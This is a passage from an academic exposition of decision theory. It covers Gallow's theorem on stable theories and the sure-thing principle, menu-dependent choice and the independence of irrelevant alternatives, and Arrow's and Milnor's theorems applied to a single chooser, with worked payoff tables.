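The host has already acted, so the choice cannot affect whether there was a split. If there was one, A and B pay the same, and if there was not, the chooser is playing the basic game, in which A and B are equal. Even the weak sure-thing principle then requires A and B to be equal overall. But supposing the chooser takes A, A is worth 0.2 × $50 = $10 and B is worth 0.2 × $50 + 0.8 × $100 = $90. Supposing the chooser takes B, A is worth $100 and B is worth nothing. These are also the conditional expected values in the biased game, so the theory must rank the boxes the same way in both games. But A has to be better than B in the biased game and equal to B in the split game, so the theory cannot meet all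 these requirements.

The argument works for any probability δ of the host stepping in that is strictly between zero and one half. The probability of a split is then 2δ. In general, one can add a state in which every option is worth β, and give it probability 1 − α if the chooser takes A and zero otherwise. This turns every entry x in A's column into αx + (1 − α)β. The split game has α = 0.8 and β = $50, which turn $0 and $100 into $10 and $90. By repeating or reversing such steps, one can multiply any column by a positive number and add any constant to it. Under the weak principle and Risk Neutrality, these changes must not affect the ranking.

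### The second proof

The second proposition needs only the weak principle, but it relies on the "ignore" condition. A prize of $60 is in one of three boxes, and each box pays only if the prize is there. The chooser's pick is evidence about where it is:

| | Prize in A | Prize in B | Prize in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the chooser takes A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Probability if the chooser takes B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
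| Probability if the chooser takes C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A leaves the problem unchanged, so a stable theory must rank all three equally. If the prize is in C, boxes A and B both pay nothing. The weak principle therefore requires A and B to be equal supposing the prize is not in C. On that supposition, the conditional expected values are:

| | Supposing the chooser takes A | Supposing the chooser takes B | Supposing the chooser takes C |
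|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $24 | $20 | $45 |
| Value of B | $36 | $40 | $15 |
| Value of C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Risk Neutrality lets us treat these as known amounts. C is then universally uniformly dominated, so A and B must both be rational, and the "ignore" condition requires that they remain so when C is removed. But without C, A pays at most $24 and B at least $36, so A is irrational, which is a contradiction.

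### Accepting instability

PhilArchive lists no citations of Gallow's paper, so arguments about how to respond to the theorem have to draw on work written for other purposes. Orthodox causalists can accept instability, as Armendt does.

The split game shows how CDT avoids the contradiction. Let q be the chooser's probability for taking A. CDT favours A when $100 × (1 − q) exceeds $80 × q, so the boxes tie when q is 5/9. The host could have split the money only if the chooser was going to take A, so supposing that the host did not split it lowers q from 5/9 to 1/2. The boxes in the basic game tie when q is 1/2, as the sure-thing principle requires. CDT satisfies the principle by letting the option probabilities change when the chooser supposes something about the world, which stable theories cannot do.

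Accepting instability does not help every causalist. Gallow points out that Skyrms's and Joyce's accounts are unstable, because the chooser's starting probabilities can affect where deliberation ends, yet still violate the sure-thing principle. In the biased game, the chooser at equilibrium is 5/9 confident of taking A, which exactly cancels A's advantage, so the two boxes tie. If we suppose that the host stayed out, deliberation ends at 1/2 and the boxes tie again. If we suppose that the host stepped in, A is better. The possibility that the host stepped in should therefore break the tie in A's favor, but it does not.

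Causalists who want to keep the principle therefore need orthodox CDT, including its advice in Three Doors. They can say that someone nearly certain of taking X is close to making a terrible mistake, and that CDT will favour P as soon as that person becomes less sure of taking X. That seems a fair description of how CDT guides someone who keeps deliberating. But someone who acts on CDT's first recommendation gets nothing when they could have had $100 for certain.

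### Giving up the sure-thing principle

Supporters of stable theories generally have to give up the sure-thing principle, but they do so at different points:

| Theory | Basic game | Biased and split games | Where it violates the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Equal ($0 each) | A better ($10 against $0) | Split game |
| Graded ratifiability | Equal (shortfalls of $100) | A better (shortfalls of $80 and $100) | Split game |
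| Equilibrium theory | Equal | Equal | Biased game |

Gallow uses the equilibrium theory to show that stable theories exist. It counts an option as rational if at least one equilibrium gives it a positive probability. Arntzenius's account, which uses only the best equilibria, is also stable. Benchmark theory, with the average as its benchmark, agrees with graded ratifiability in all three games.

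EDT favours A in the split game because taking A is evidence of a split, which brings $50 whichever box the chooser takes. To a causalist, this is the same mistake as one-boxing. Graded ratifiability favours A for a different reason. Someone who takes B is certain to have passed up $100, while someone who takes A has a 20% chance of having lost nothing, so the expected loss is $80 for A and $100 for B. A risk-neutral person could reasonably care about that difference, even though the boxes tie whether or not there was a split.

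This suggests restricting the sure-thing principle, as Jeffrey proposed, to cases where the event E is statistically independent of the options, so that E is equally probable whichever option the chooser takes. The biased game meets this condition, but the split game does not. EDT, graded ratifiability for two options and benchmark theory with the average as its benchmark all satisfy the narrower principle, because the part of their comparison that depends on E gets the same weight for both options when E is independent of them. The equilibrium theory violates it in the biased game.

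Pearl considers Jeffrey's restriction too strong. If people of one sex are more likely to seek a treatment, the restriction stops us from reasoning separately about men and women, even though the treatment does not change anyone's sex. Pearl thinks it is enough to rule out causal influence. A causalist who agrees cannot treat the split game as an exception, so must choose between stability and the sure-thing principle. Gallow chooses stability. Gallow's theory favours options when choosing them is good evidence that they would improve things, and Gallow accepts that in some unusual cases it recommends a causally dominated option.

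Rejecting the principle also has a practical disadvantage, because someone who accepts it can ignore every state in which two options tie, as with the bet on the end of the world. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility drops the principle so that people can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Briggs objects that followers of the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak denies that this makes them irrational but admits that it is a disadvantage.

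### Denying that the ranking is complete

The basic game shows only that a stable theory must treat A and B alike. It doesn't follow that they are equally rational unless we rule out that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as rational as the other. Weatherson rejects complete rankings, so he could block the first proof at this step.

Gallow replies that anyone who believes in incomparable options can read "as rational as" to mean "not less rational than". Gallow claims that this relation is complete and transitive whenever the original relation is transitive. It is complete, but it need not be transitive. Suppose a career in law and a career in music are incomparable, and remain so if the law job pays $1 more. Law is not less rational than music, and music is not less rational than law with the extra dollar, but law is less rational than law with the extra dollar.

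With two options, this failure does not affect the first proof, but the new reading makes the sure-thing principle much harder to accept. Suppose two careers are incomparable if E is false, and one pays $1 more if E is true. The principle would now require the chooser to prefer the better-paid career overall. People who believe in incomparability usually deny that a dollar can settle such a choice, so they have good reason to reject the principle in this form while keeping it for options that are exactly equal. Giving up completeness is therefore a way to avoid the theorem, but the resulting theory gives less advice.

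### Treating known and expected amounts differently

The first proposition depends on Risk Neutrality. One stable theory ignores probabilities and adds up each option's values across all possible states. It respects the sure-thing principle and never favours a universally uniformly dominated option. In the biased game, A's total is $200 and B's is $100, and in the split game each totals $150, so the theory avoids the contradiction. But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of $100 like a near certainty of $100, which no one should accept.

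A more promising idea is to allow for risk aversion. Solomon, for instance, uses a risk-averse version of CDT to justify taking the Frustrater's envelope. This does not avoid Gallow's theorem, because Risk Neutrality applies only to choosers who are neutral about risk. A theory that permits others to prefer a certain $50 to a 50% chance of $100 must still specify what a risk-neutral chooser should do in the three games. To avoid the theorem, its defenders would have to hold that a risk-neutral person may value $50 and a 50% chance of $100 equally but must treat them differently when choosing.

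## Choices that depend on the menu

Under graded ratifiability and benchmark theory, the evaluation of an option depends on how it compares with the others, so adding an option can change how the rest are evaluated. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) forbids one such change, in which an option that is impermissible on a small menu becomes permissible when the menu grows. In a decision that Gallow calls Utility Cycle, almost every version of causal decision theory seems to violate IIA, and people who follow the theory can end up paying for a box they could have had for free.

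### Three conditions with one name

In a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner who can have steak or chicken orders steak. The waiter then mentions fish, and the diner orders chicken instead. IIA explains why this looks irrational. Chicken was impermissible when steak was the only alternative, and adding fish cannot make it permissible. Switching to fish would have been fine, because IIA allows a new option to make old ones impermissible.

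In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) calls this condition property alpha. Equivalently, an option that is permissible on a menu stays permissible when other options are removed.

Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings uses a different condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how each person ranks those two. To test it, one changes people's opinions of other alternatives but keeps the list of alternatives fixed, whereas testing property alpha means changing the list while the chooser's beliefs and values stay the same.

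Podgorski uses the name in *Tournament Decision Theory* for yet another condition, that the comparison between A and B may depend only on U(A | A), U(B | A), U(A | B) and U(B | B). As before, U(B | A) is the causal expected value of B on the supposition that the chooser takes A. A theory can satisfy Podgorski's condition and violate property alpha, or the reverse.

Podgorski's condition is very demanding for any theory that gives each option an overall score. Suppose that U(A | A), U(A | C), U(C | A) and U(C | C) are all 5. Swapping the names A and C changes nothing, so the two options must have the same score and compare in the same way with a third option, B. But U(B | A) and U(A | B) can differ by any amount from U(B | C) and U(C | B), so none of those numbers can affect the comparison. The only numbers left are each option's value on the supposition that the chooser takes it, which are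 EDT's values. A causalist who wants to satisfy Podgorski's condition therefore can't use overall scores.

### Menus that carry information

Some violations of property alpha are sensible. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the smaller of two slices. If the host then adds a slice bigger than either, the guest takes the larger of the original two, which they would have refused before. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

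A menu can also provide information. In an example that Gallow adapts from Sen, a guest at their boss's house picks soda when the boss offers soda or beer, to avoid looking like a drunkard. If the boss offers whiskey as well, the guest picks beer, which now looks moderate. The guest cares how the boss will see their choice, and the offer of whiskey is evidence about that.

One could restore consistency by describing the options more fully, for example as "taking the largest slice" and "taking the second-largest slice". But if every change of menu creates new options, no option ever appears on two menus and IIA rules out nothing. Applying IIA therefore requires an account of when a smaller decision is part of a larger one.

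Gallow starts with what he calls the Simple View. The smaller decision is part of the larger if each option keeps the same value in each state, and each state keeps the same probability given each option. The whiskey example fails this test because adding whiskey changes the value of choosing soda or beer. The options in Utility Cycle pass it.

### The Utility Cycle

A predictor has forecast which of three boxes the chooser will take. It has left $100 in one of the remaining two boxes and a bill for $100 in the other.

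| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is 80% reliable. Whichever box the chooser takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast that box and a 10% chance that it forecast each of the others. Supposing the chooser takes A, for example, B is worth 0.8 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. The other values are:

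| | Supposing the chooser takes A | Supposing the chooser takes B | Supposing the chooser takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $0 | −$70 | $70 |
| Value of B | $70 | $0 | −$70 |
| Value of C | −$70 | $70 | $0 |

If C is taken off the menu, the predictor may still have wrongly forecast C, so the probabilities stay the same. If the chooser takes A, B is worth $70 and A is worth $0. If the chooser takes B, B is worth $0 and A is worth −$70, so B is $70 better than A either way. By the same arithmetic, C is $70 better than B if A is off the menu, and A is $70 better than C if B is off the menu.

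Gallow derives these verdicts from a weak principle called Minimal CDT, which covers only menus of two options. Under this principle, an option is required if it has the higher causal expected value whichever of the two the chooser takes. Orthodox CDT, benchmark theory, the equilibrium theories and Gallow's own theory all satisfy the principle.

Each box is therefore impermissible on one of the two-box menus that include it. If any box is permissible when all three are available, adding an option has made it permissible, and the theory violates IIA. For instance, if A is permissible on the full menu, then adding C to the menu of A and B has made A permissible. EDT avoids this violation because each box is worth $0 on the supposition that the chooser takes it, so the boxes tie both in pairs and on the full menu.

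### Choosing in stages and paying to switch

The cycle also makes the result depend on the order in which the boxes are offered. Suppose a chooser who follows Minimal CDT is first offered A, and chooses between B and C if they refuse it. They know they would then take C, so they are in effect choosing between A and C, and must take A. If they are offered B first instead, they know that after refusing it they would take A over C, so they are in effect choosing between B and A, and must take B.

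This conflicts with another attractive principle, that someone who may pass over an option on the full menu should also be allowed to refuse it first and then choose among the rest. Gallow limits the principle to people who are certain that they will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. If B is permissible on the full menu, the chooser may pass over A on that menu but must take A in one staged version. If B is impermissible on the full menu and something else is permissible, the chooser may pass over B on that menu but must take B in the other staged version.

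Someone can make money from these preferences. Suppose the chooser names a box, an assistant goes to fetch it, and the predictor forecasts which box the assistant will finally take. If the chooser names A, the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60 and rules out C. B is worth $70 more than A whichever one the assistant fetches, so paying $60 gives the chooser an expected gain of $10, and minimal CDT requires paying. Knowing about the offers in advance does not help, because the assistant offers a switch to C if the chooser names B, and a switch to A if the chooser names C.

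After switching, the chooser has an 80% chance of finding nothing, a 10% chance of finding $100 and a 10% chance of finding the bill. The box is worth $0 on average, so the chooser loses $60 per round. They could have had the same box free by naming it at the start and refusing to switch.

In another version, the chooser can pay $60 at the start to have the assistant offer B first instead of A. They expect to take whichever box comes first, and they value B at $70 more than A, so they pay. If they instead refused to pay, turned down A and then took B, they would be $60 better off whatever the predictor forecast.

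Causalists usually explain why two-boxers end up with less money by saying that the predictor gives them less to choose from. That explanation fails here, because a person who is indifferent between the boxes refuses to switch and keeps the $60 in exactly the same circumstances. Gallow advises causalists to accept the loss and compare it to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually rational acts ruin a shared resource. Someone who cannot bind their future self has to treat that self almost as another person. The comparison is imperfect, because villagers who overgraze a common have competing interests, while the chooser wants the same money throughout.

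### Benchmark theory and dreadful options

Benchmark theory avoids the cycle on the full menu, where it gives all three boxes the same score, but it is sensitive to the menu in a more troubling way. Writing b(K) for the benchmark in state K, the score of an option A is:

S(A) = Σ P(K | A) × (v(A, K) − b(K))

Wedgwood motivates the theory with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times and Gandalf replies that we can decide only what to do with the time we have. On this view, a choice should depend on how much better or worse each option is than the others within a state, and not on how good the state itself is, because the chooser cannot affect which state obtains. Subtracting the benchmark removes the difference between good and bad states.

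The benchmark could be the average, the best or the worst value in each state, and which one is used can matter even with two options. Suppose that in the Psychopath Button, the agent's choice reveals for certain whether they are a psychopath. With the worst value as the benchmark, pressing and refraining both score 0, because each is the worse option in the state it reveals. With the average, pressing scores −45 and refraining scores −5. Wedgwood rejects the worst value as a benchmark because it does not capture this difference.

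Using the average creates a problem when the menu grows. Suppose that A and B have these payoffs:

| | Value in K1 | Value in K2 | Probability of K1 given the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The benchmark is 0.5 in both states, so A scores −0.5 and B scores 0.5. B wins, as it should, because it strictly dominates A.

Now add an option C, which pays −30 in K1 and −1 in K2. The benchmark falls to (0 + 1 − 30)/3 ≈ −9.67 in K1 and to (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 in K2. The new scores are:

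- A: 0.9 × 9.67 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 8.70
- B: 0.1 × 10.67 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 1.97

C scores below zero whatever its probabilities are, so A is now the best option. Nobody would consider taking C, yet its presence makes it rational to take A, which is worse than B in both states. Because C is so bad in K1, the other options compare well there, and A scores highly because it is evidence of K1. This is very close to the mistake Wedgwood criticises in EDT.

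Wedgwood recognises that dreadful options are always available, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise, and that they should not affect which of the sensible options is best. Wedgwood's remedy is to leave out of the average any option that the chooser is virtually certain never to take, and any option that another at least weakly dominates. In the example, B dominates both A and C, so only B is left.

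Podgorski objects that this restriction is ad hoc, since a defender of EDT could also get two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by excluding dominated options. Following Briggs, he adds that a tiny change in the payoffs can have an enormous effect. Suppose a traveller is hiding from Death, whose forecasts are always right, and can go to any of three cities:

| | Death forecasts Aleppo | Death forecasts Damascus | Death forecasts Babylon |
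|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Babylon counts towards the average, Aleppo scores about −266, Damascus about −366 and Babylon 0, so the traveller should go to Babylon. Wedgwood's restriction excludes Babylon as too absurd to consider because both other cities weakly dominate it, and Aleppo then wins. But if going to Babylon were a thousandth of a unit better when Death forecasts Babylon, neither city would dominate it, and the traveller would have to go there.

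Wedgwood could still exclude Babylon if the traveller is virtually certain not to go there. But benchmark theory's advice would then depend on how likely the traveller is to choose each option, and one of its main attractions is that it avoids this dependence.

### Accepting menu dependence

Wedgwood's restriction does not save IIA, and it isn't meant to. Wedgwood rejects the condition and gives a case in which benchmark theory must violate it:

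| | Value in K1 | Value in K2 | Probability of K1 given the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $900 | 0.1 |
| B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.1 |
| C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.9 |

In pairwise choices, A beats B by 305 to −305, B beats C by −710 to −810, and C beats A by 45 to −405. On the full menu, the restriction removes A because C weakly dominates it, and B then beats C. B is therefore impermissible when the only other option is A, but required when C is added.

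Wedgwood argues that this is not a problem, because nobody can face both menus at once, so a chooser needs only a ranking for the menu they have. A person who thinks about only some of the options on that menu should rank them as they would after considering all of them. Benchmark theory meets this requirement because the full menu determines the benchmarks.

The difference between the menus cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also excuse Morgenbesser's diner. Wedgwood has to add that an option's value depends on how it compares with all its serious rivals, including those the chooser will not take. In the case above, that seems a strange reason to take B while A is still available.

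Barnett also rejects IIA, but in his theory a third option never changes which of two options you should prefer. According to Gallow, Barnett holds that you should prefer A to B exactly when you would prefer A if they were the only two options. Barnett accepts that these preferences can form a cycle, as they do with the three boxes. Cyclic preferences do not determine a best option, so the theory needs a further rule for choosing from a larger menu.

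### Tournaments between options

Podgorski supplies such a rule by treating the decision as a tournament. Every pair of options plays a match in two legs, one on the supposition that the chooser takes A and the other on the supposition that they take B. A defeats B if its total margin over the two legs is positive:

[U(A | A) − U(B | A)] + [U(A | B) − U(B | B)] > 0

This gives the same result as comparing shortfalls in graded ratifiability. The permissible options form the smallest group whose members each defeat every option outside it. If one option defeats all the others, it is the only permissible one. In the Utility Cycle, each box defeats one of the other two and loses to the other, so all three are permissible.

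Dreadful options affect the verdicts of Podgorski's theory much less than those of benchmark theory. When C yields −30 or −1, B defeats both A and C and is required, as it was before C was added. More generally, adding an impermissible option never affects which other options are permissible. A strictly dominated option is permissible only if the option that dominates it is also permissible. The theory can still violate IIA, but only when the added option is permissible.

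A case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden shows what such a violation looks like. A demon who is always right has filled three crates:

| | Demon forecast A | Demon forecast B | Demon forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B defeats A by 1, C defeats B by 1, and A defeats C by 1,000. With only A and B on the menu, B is required. Adding C creates a cycle and makes all three permissible. Podgorski finds this verdict reasonable in a puzzling case, and better than the verdict that only C is permissible, which Hare and Hedden think causalists must accept. But someone who takes B or C is certain to get nothing, while someone who takes A gets 1,000. The verdict doesn't reflect this difference because a win by 1,000 counts the same in the tournament as a win by 1.

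### No New Cycles

Gallow also starts from pairwise comparisons but considers their strength. The chooser lists the pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, crossing out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. If two preferences are equally strong, the chooser tries both orders, and an option is permissible if it ranks first in at least one of them.

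In one of Gallow's examples, the chooser has reason to prefer P to Q with strength 115, Q to R with strength 80, and R to P with strength 15. Gallow's method crosses out the weakest preference, which leaves P at the top, so P is required. Podgorski's tournament would permit all three. In the crates case, Gallow's method permits A and B but not C. In the Utility Cycle, the three preferences are equally strong, and the method permits every box.

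Gallow wants to keep IIA, although the example with P, Q and R and the Utility Cycle both seem to violate it. He adds a condition to the Simple View, No New Cycles, under which a smaller decision is part of a larger one only if the additional options do not form a cycle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. In the Utility Cycle, adding C to A and B creates a new argument for A, since A is better than C and C is better than B. According to Gallow, C is therefore a relevant alternative, so IIA does not apply.

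Other ways of narrowing the condition go too far. Suppose the smaller decision counted as part of the larger only if the chooser assigned the same probability to choosing each option in both. Then anyone who gave C some chance on the full menu would face an unrelated decision when C was missing, and IIA would hardly ever apply. Suppose instead that the states had to keep the same unconditional probabilities. Those probabilities shift during deliberation, so a chooser could end up facing a different decision just by thinking about what to do.

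No New Cycles leaves IIA with some force, and orthodox CDT still violates it. Suppose a predictor is 80% reliable about whether the chooser will take G. If it predicted G, it put $60 in G. Otherwise it put $50 in each of two identical boxes, F and F*. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take any of the three gives a 60% probability to the money being in F and F*. F is then worth $30 and G is worth $24, so CDT permits F. If F* is removed and she thinks she is equally likely to take F or G, F is worth $25 and G is worth $30, so CDT forbids F. Adding a duplicate of F therefore makes F permissible without creating a cycle.

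The proposal's weakness is that it uses a theory's own pairwise verdicts to decide which alternatives are relevant. A theory whose verdicts form a cycle is therefore exempt from IIA in the very cases where IIA would count against it. Someone who already accepts Minimal CDT may find Gallow's explanation of the exemption convincing, but a defender of EDT has no reason to accept it. The proposal also doesn't resolve the problem of the $60 fee, as Gallow admits.

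### Treating the cycle as a dilemma

William Harper, who introduced Death in Damascus with Gibbard, held that decisions like the Utility Cycle are dilemmas in which no option is permissible. This view satisfies IIA because no box becomes permissible when the menu grows. Oddly, it also implies that someone who cannot choose rationally among three boxes could do so if any one of them were removed.

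It also doesn't stop the chooser from losing money. Even if no box is permissible on the full menu, the chooser has to name one. The assistant's offer then leaves only two options, and anyone who accepts Minimal CDT must pay the $60.

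## Arrow's and Milnor's theorems for a single chooser

In the Utility Cycle, a chooser's preferences between pairs of boxes form a cycle. Condorcet found that majority votes can do the same. Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings also applies to one person combining several rankings of the same options. Those rankings might come from different criteria, such as price and comfort, or from different states of the world.

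### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered methods that take each voter's ranking of some alternatives, with ties allowed, and produce an overall ranking. His five conditions have counterparts for a single chooser:

| Condition | Voters | One person's criteria | States of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method can handle any combination of voters' rankings | It can handle any combination of rankings by the criteria | It can handle any pattern of better and worse outcomes |
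| Ordering | The overall ranking is complete and transitive | Same | Same |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too | If A is better by every criterion, the chooser prefers A | If A has a better outcome in every state, the chooser prefers A |
| Independence | The ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two | It depends only on which of the two is better by each criterion | It depends only on which of the two is better in each state |
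| No dictator | No voter's strict preferences always prevail | No criterion always prevails | No state always prevails |

Independence here is Arrow's condition, not the menu condition from the previous section. The theorem is that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and finitely many voters.

The proof starts with the group of all voters and shrinks it. A group is decisive if the overall ranking puts one alternative above another whenever every member of the group does. The group of all voters is decisive by weak Pareto.

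A group that prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group gets A ranked above C when its members prefer A to C and all other voters prefer C to A. Let the members rank the alternatives A, C, B, and let everyone else put C above both A and B. A is then above C overall because the group prevails, and C is above B because everyone agrees on that. By transitivity, A is above B, however the other voters rank A against B. By independence, the group decides A over B whenever all its members prefer A to B. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

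Now split a decisive group of two or more voters into two parts, and give people Condorcet's rankings:

- First part: A, B, C
- Second part: B, C, A
- Everyone else: C, A, B

Both parts prefer B to C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C, the first part prevails against everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. If A is not above C, then B is above A, and the second part prevails, because only its members prefer B to A. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

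### One person with several criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for Condorcet's cycle inside individual people. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
| Looks | Y | Z | X |
| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

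Partner X is better than partner Y on two of three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. May attributed these cycles to the students picking whichever partner was better on more criteria.

All 17 cycles ran in the direction that May's explanation predicts, which is stronger evidence of a real pattern than their frequency. Students who tossed a coin for each pair would have produced cycles about 25% of the time, close to the observed 27% (17 of 62), but only about half of those cycles would have run in that direction. The chance that 17 cycles produced by coin tosses would all do so is about 1 in 131,000. However, the choices were hypothetical, and students could not declare a tie.

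A single person can give up the condition against dictators more easily than a group can. Take a patient who always picks the safer treatment and considers cost only when two treatments are equally safe. Safety is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this treats nobody unfairly. The drawback is that no saving, however large, can make up for even a tiny increase in risk.

The philosopher Susan Hurley instead rejected unrestricted domain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Voters could have had different preferences about the same candidates, but a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way, so it makes little sense to require a method that works for every conceivable ranking.

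Other versions of the theorem need only one set of rankings, but they replace independence with a condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if each criterion ranks A and B the same way it ranks C and D, the chooser must also rank the two pairs the same way. Someone has a good reason to reject neutrality if they think a large gain in safety can outweigh a loss on another criterion that a small gain cannot.

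### States in place of voters

When states replace voters, weak Pareto rules out strictly dominated options. A dictator would be a state whose ranking of the options the chooser always followed, as if certain that the state obtained. Hurley's objection has less force here, because bets can attach any prizes to the same states, and a decision rule should be able to handle all such bets.

The counterpart of majority voting is to prefer whichever option will probably turn out better. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that this relation, "stochastically greater than", is not always transitive. Three independent lotteries illustrate the problem:

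| Lottery | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3 for certain | $3.00 |
| B | $5 with probability 0.4, $2 with probability 0.6 | $3.20 |
| C | $4 with probability 0.6, $1 with probability 0.4 | $2.80 |

A pays more than B with probability 0.6, and C pays more than A with probability 0.6. B pays more than C with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, because it does so if it pays $5, or if it pays $2 and C pays $1. Someone who follows the rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

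People do show cycles of this sort. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that might produce them and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. But a reanalysis that allowed for random errors found evidence against both the rule and transitive theories, so the cycles don't establish that people follow the rule.

Butler and Blavatskyy conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. That is plausible for a player who must beat an opponent holding the other lottery, but what that player gets from A depends on whether the opponent holds B or C, so the three choices don't involve the same outcomes. For someone who simply wants money, the rule ignores how much more one lottery pays than another, and expected value ranks the three lotteries without a cycle.

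### When comparable values help

Expected value avoids Arrow's theorem by using information that his independence condition excludes. It isn't enough, however, to measure how good each option is by each criterion. Suppose a tenant scores two flats:

| | Quiet | Light | Total | Total with quiet scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat P | 8 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Flat Q | 5 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

If the choice of unit for quiet is arbitrary, doubling the scores changes nothing about the flats, yet it reverses the totals. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds if each scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists three kinds of extra information, any one of which makes a satisfactory method possible:

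- **Comparable levels:** flat P is better in respect of quiet than flat Q is in respect of light.
- **Comparable units:** the difference in quiet matters twice as much as the difference in light.
- **A common zero:** each score is above or below a meaningful dividing line between good and bad.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" can also help, even though they don't measure how far apart two grades are. One can rank options by their median grade, provided that "good" means the same thing for every criterion.

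Values in different states are usually comparable, because they measure how much one person wants various outcomes. Both levels and units can be compared on that person's scale, even though its zero is arbitrary. Comparability is less clear if the chooser's desires would differ between states, for instance because an illness would change them.

Comparisons between criteria are harder to make. The tenant might learn from easy cases how much more rent they would pay for a quieter street, and use that rate in harder cases. But someone who has no view about such trades cannot get one from the scores. For some conflicts, such as those between rival moral theories, it is also unclear what the common unit would be.

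### Choosing without probabilities

Even with comparable values, a chooser needs to know how much weight to give each state. Probabilities supply the weights in EDT and CDT. Without them, the chooser faces what philosophers call a decision under ignorance, for which there are four well-known rules:

- **Maximin**, from the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option with the best worst outcome.
- **Hurwicz's rule** scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The chooser sets the weight according to how pessimistic they are. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed it in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).
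- **Minimax regret**, from Savage, measures how far an option falls short of the best available outcome in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- **The Laplace rule** gives every state the same probability and picks the option with the highest expected value.

In an example from the mathematician John Milnor, each rule picks a different option:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst | Best | Largest regret | Average |
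|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The Laplace rule picks A, maximin picks B and minimax regret picks D. Hurwicz's rule picks C if it weights the best and worst outcomes equally.

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared such rules by their general properties. The version he published in 1954 uses ten axioms. The table describes these axioms in plain words, and Hurwicz's rule is assumed there to give some weight to both the best and the worst outcome.

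| Axiom | What it requires | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The ranking is complete and transitive | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the options or states makes no difference | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Continuity | If A ranks above B in a series of problems, B does not rank above A in the problem that the series approaches | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
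| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero of the value scale makes no difference | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Meets | Meets | **Fails** | Meets |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option in one state makes no difference | **Fails** | **Fails** | Meets | Meets |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of an existing state makes no difference | Meets | Meets | Meets | **Fails** |
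| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as they are | Meets | **Fails** | Meets | Meets |
| Special row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |

No rule can meet all ten, because six of them conflict. The pair (3, 0) stands for an option worth 3 in the first state and 0 in the second. By symmetry, (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie. If we duplicate the second state, the options become (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3), and column duplication requires that they still tie.

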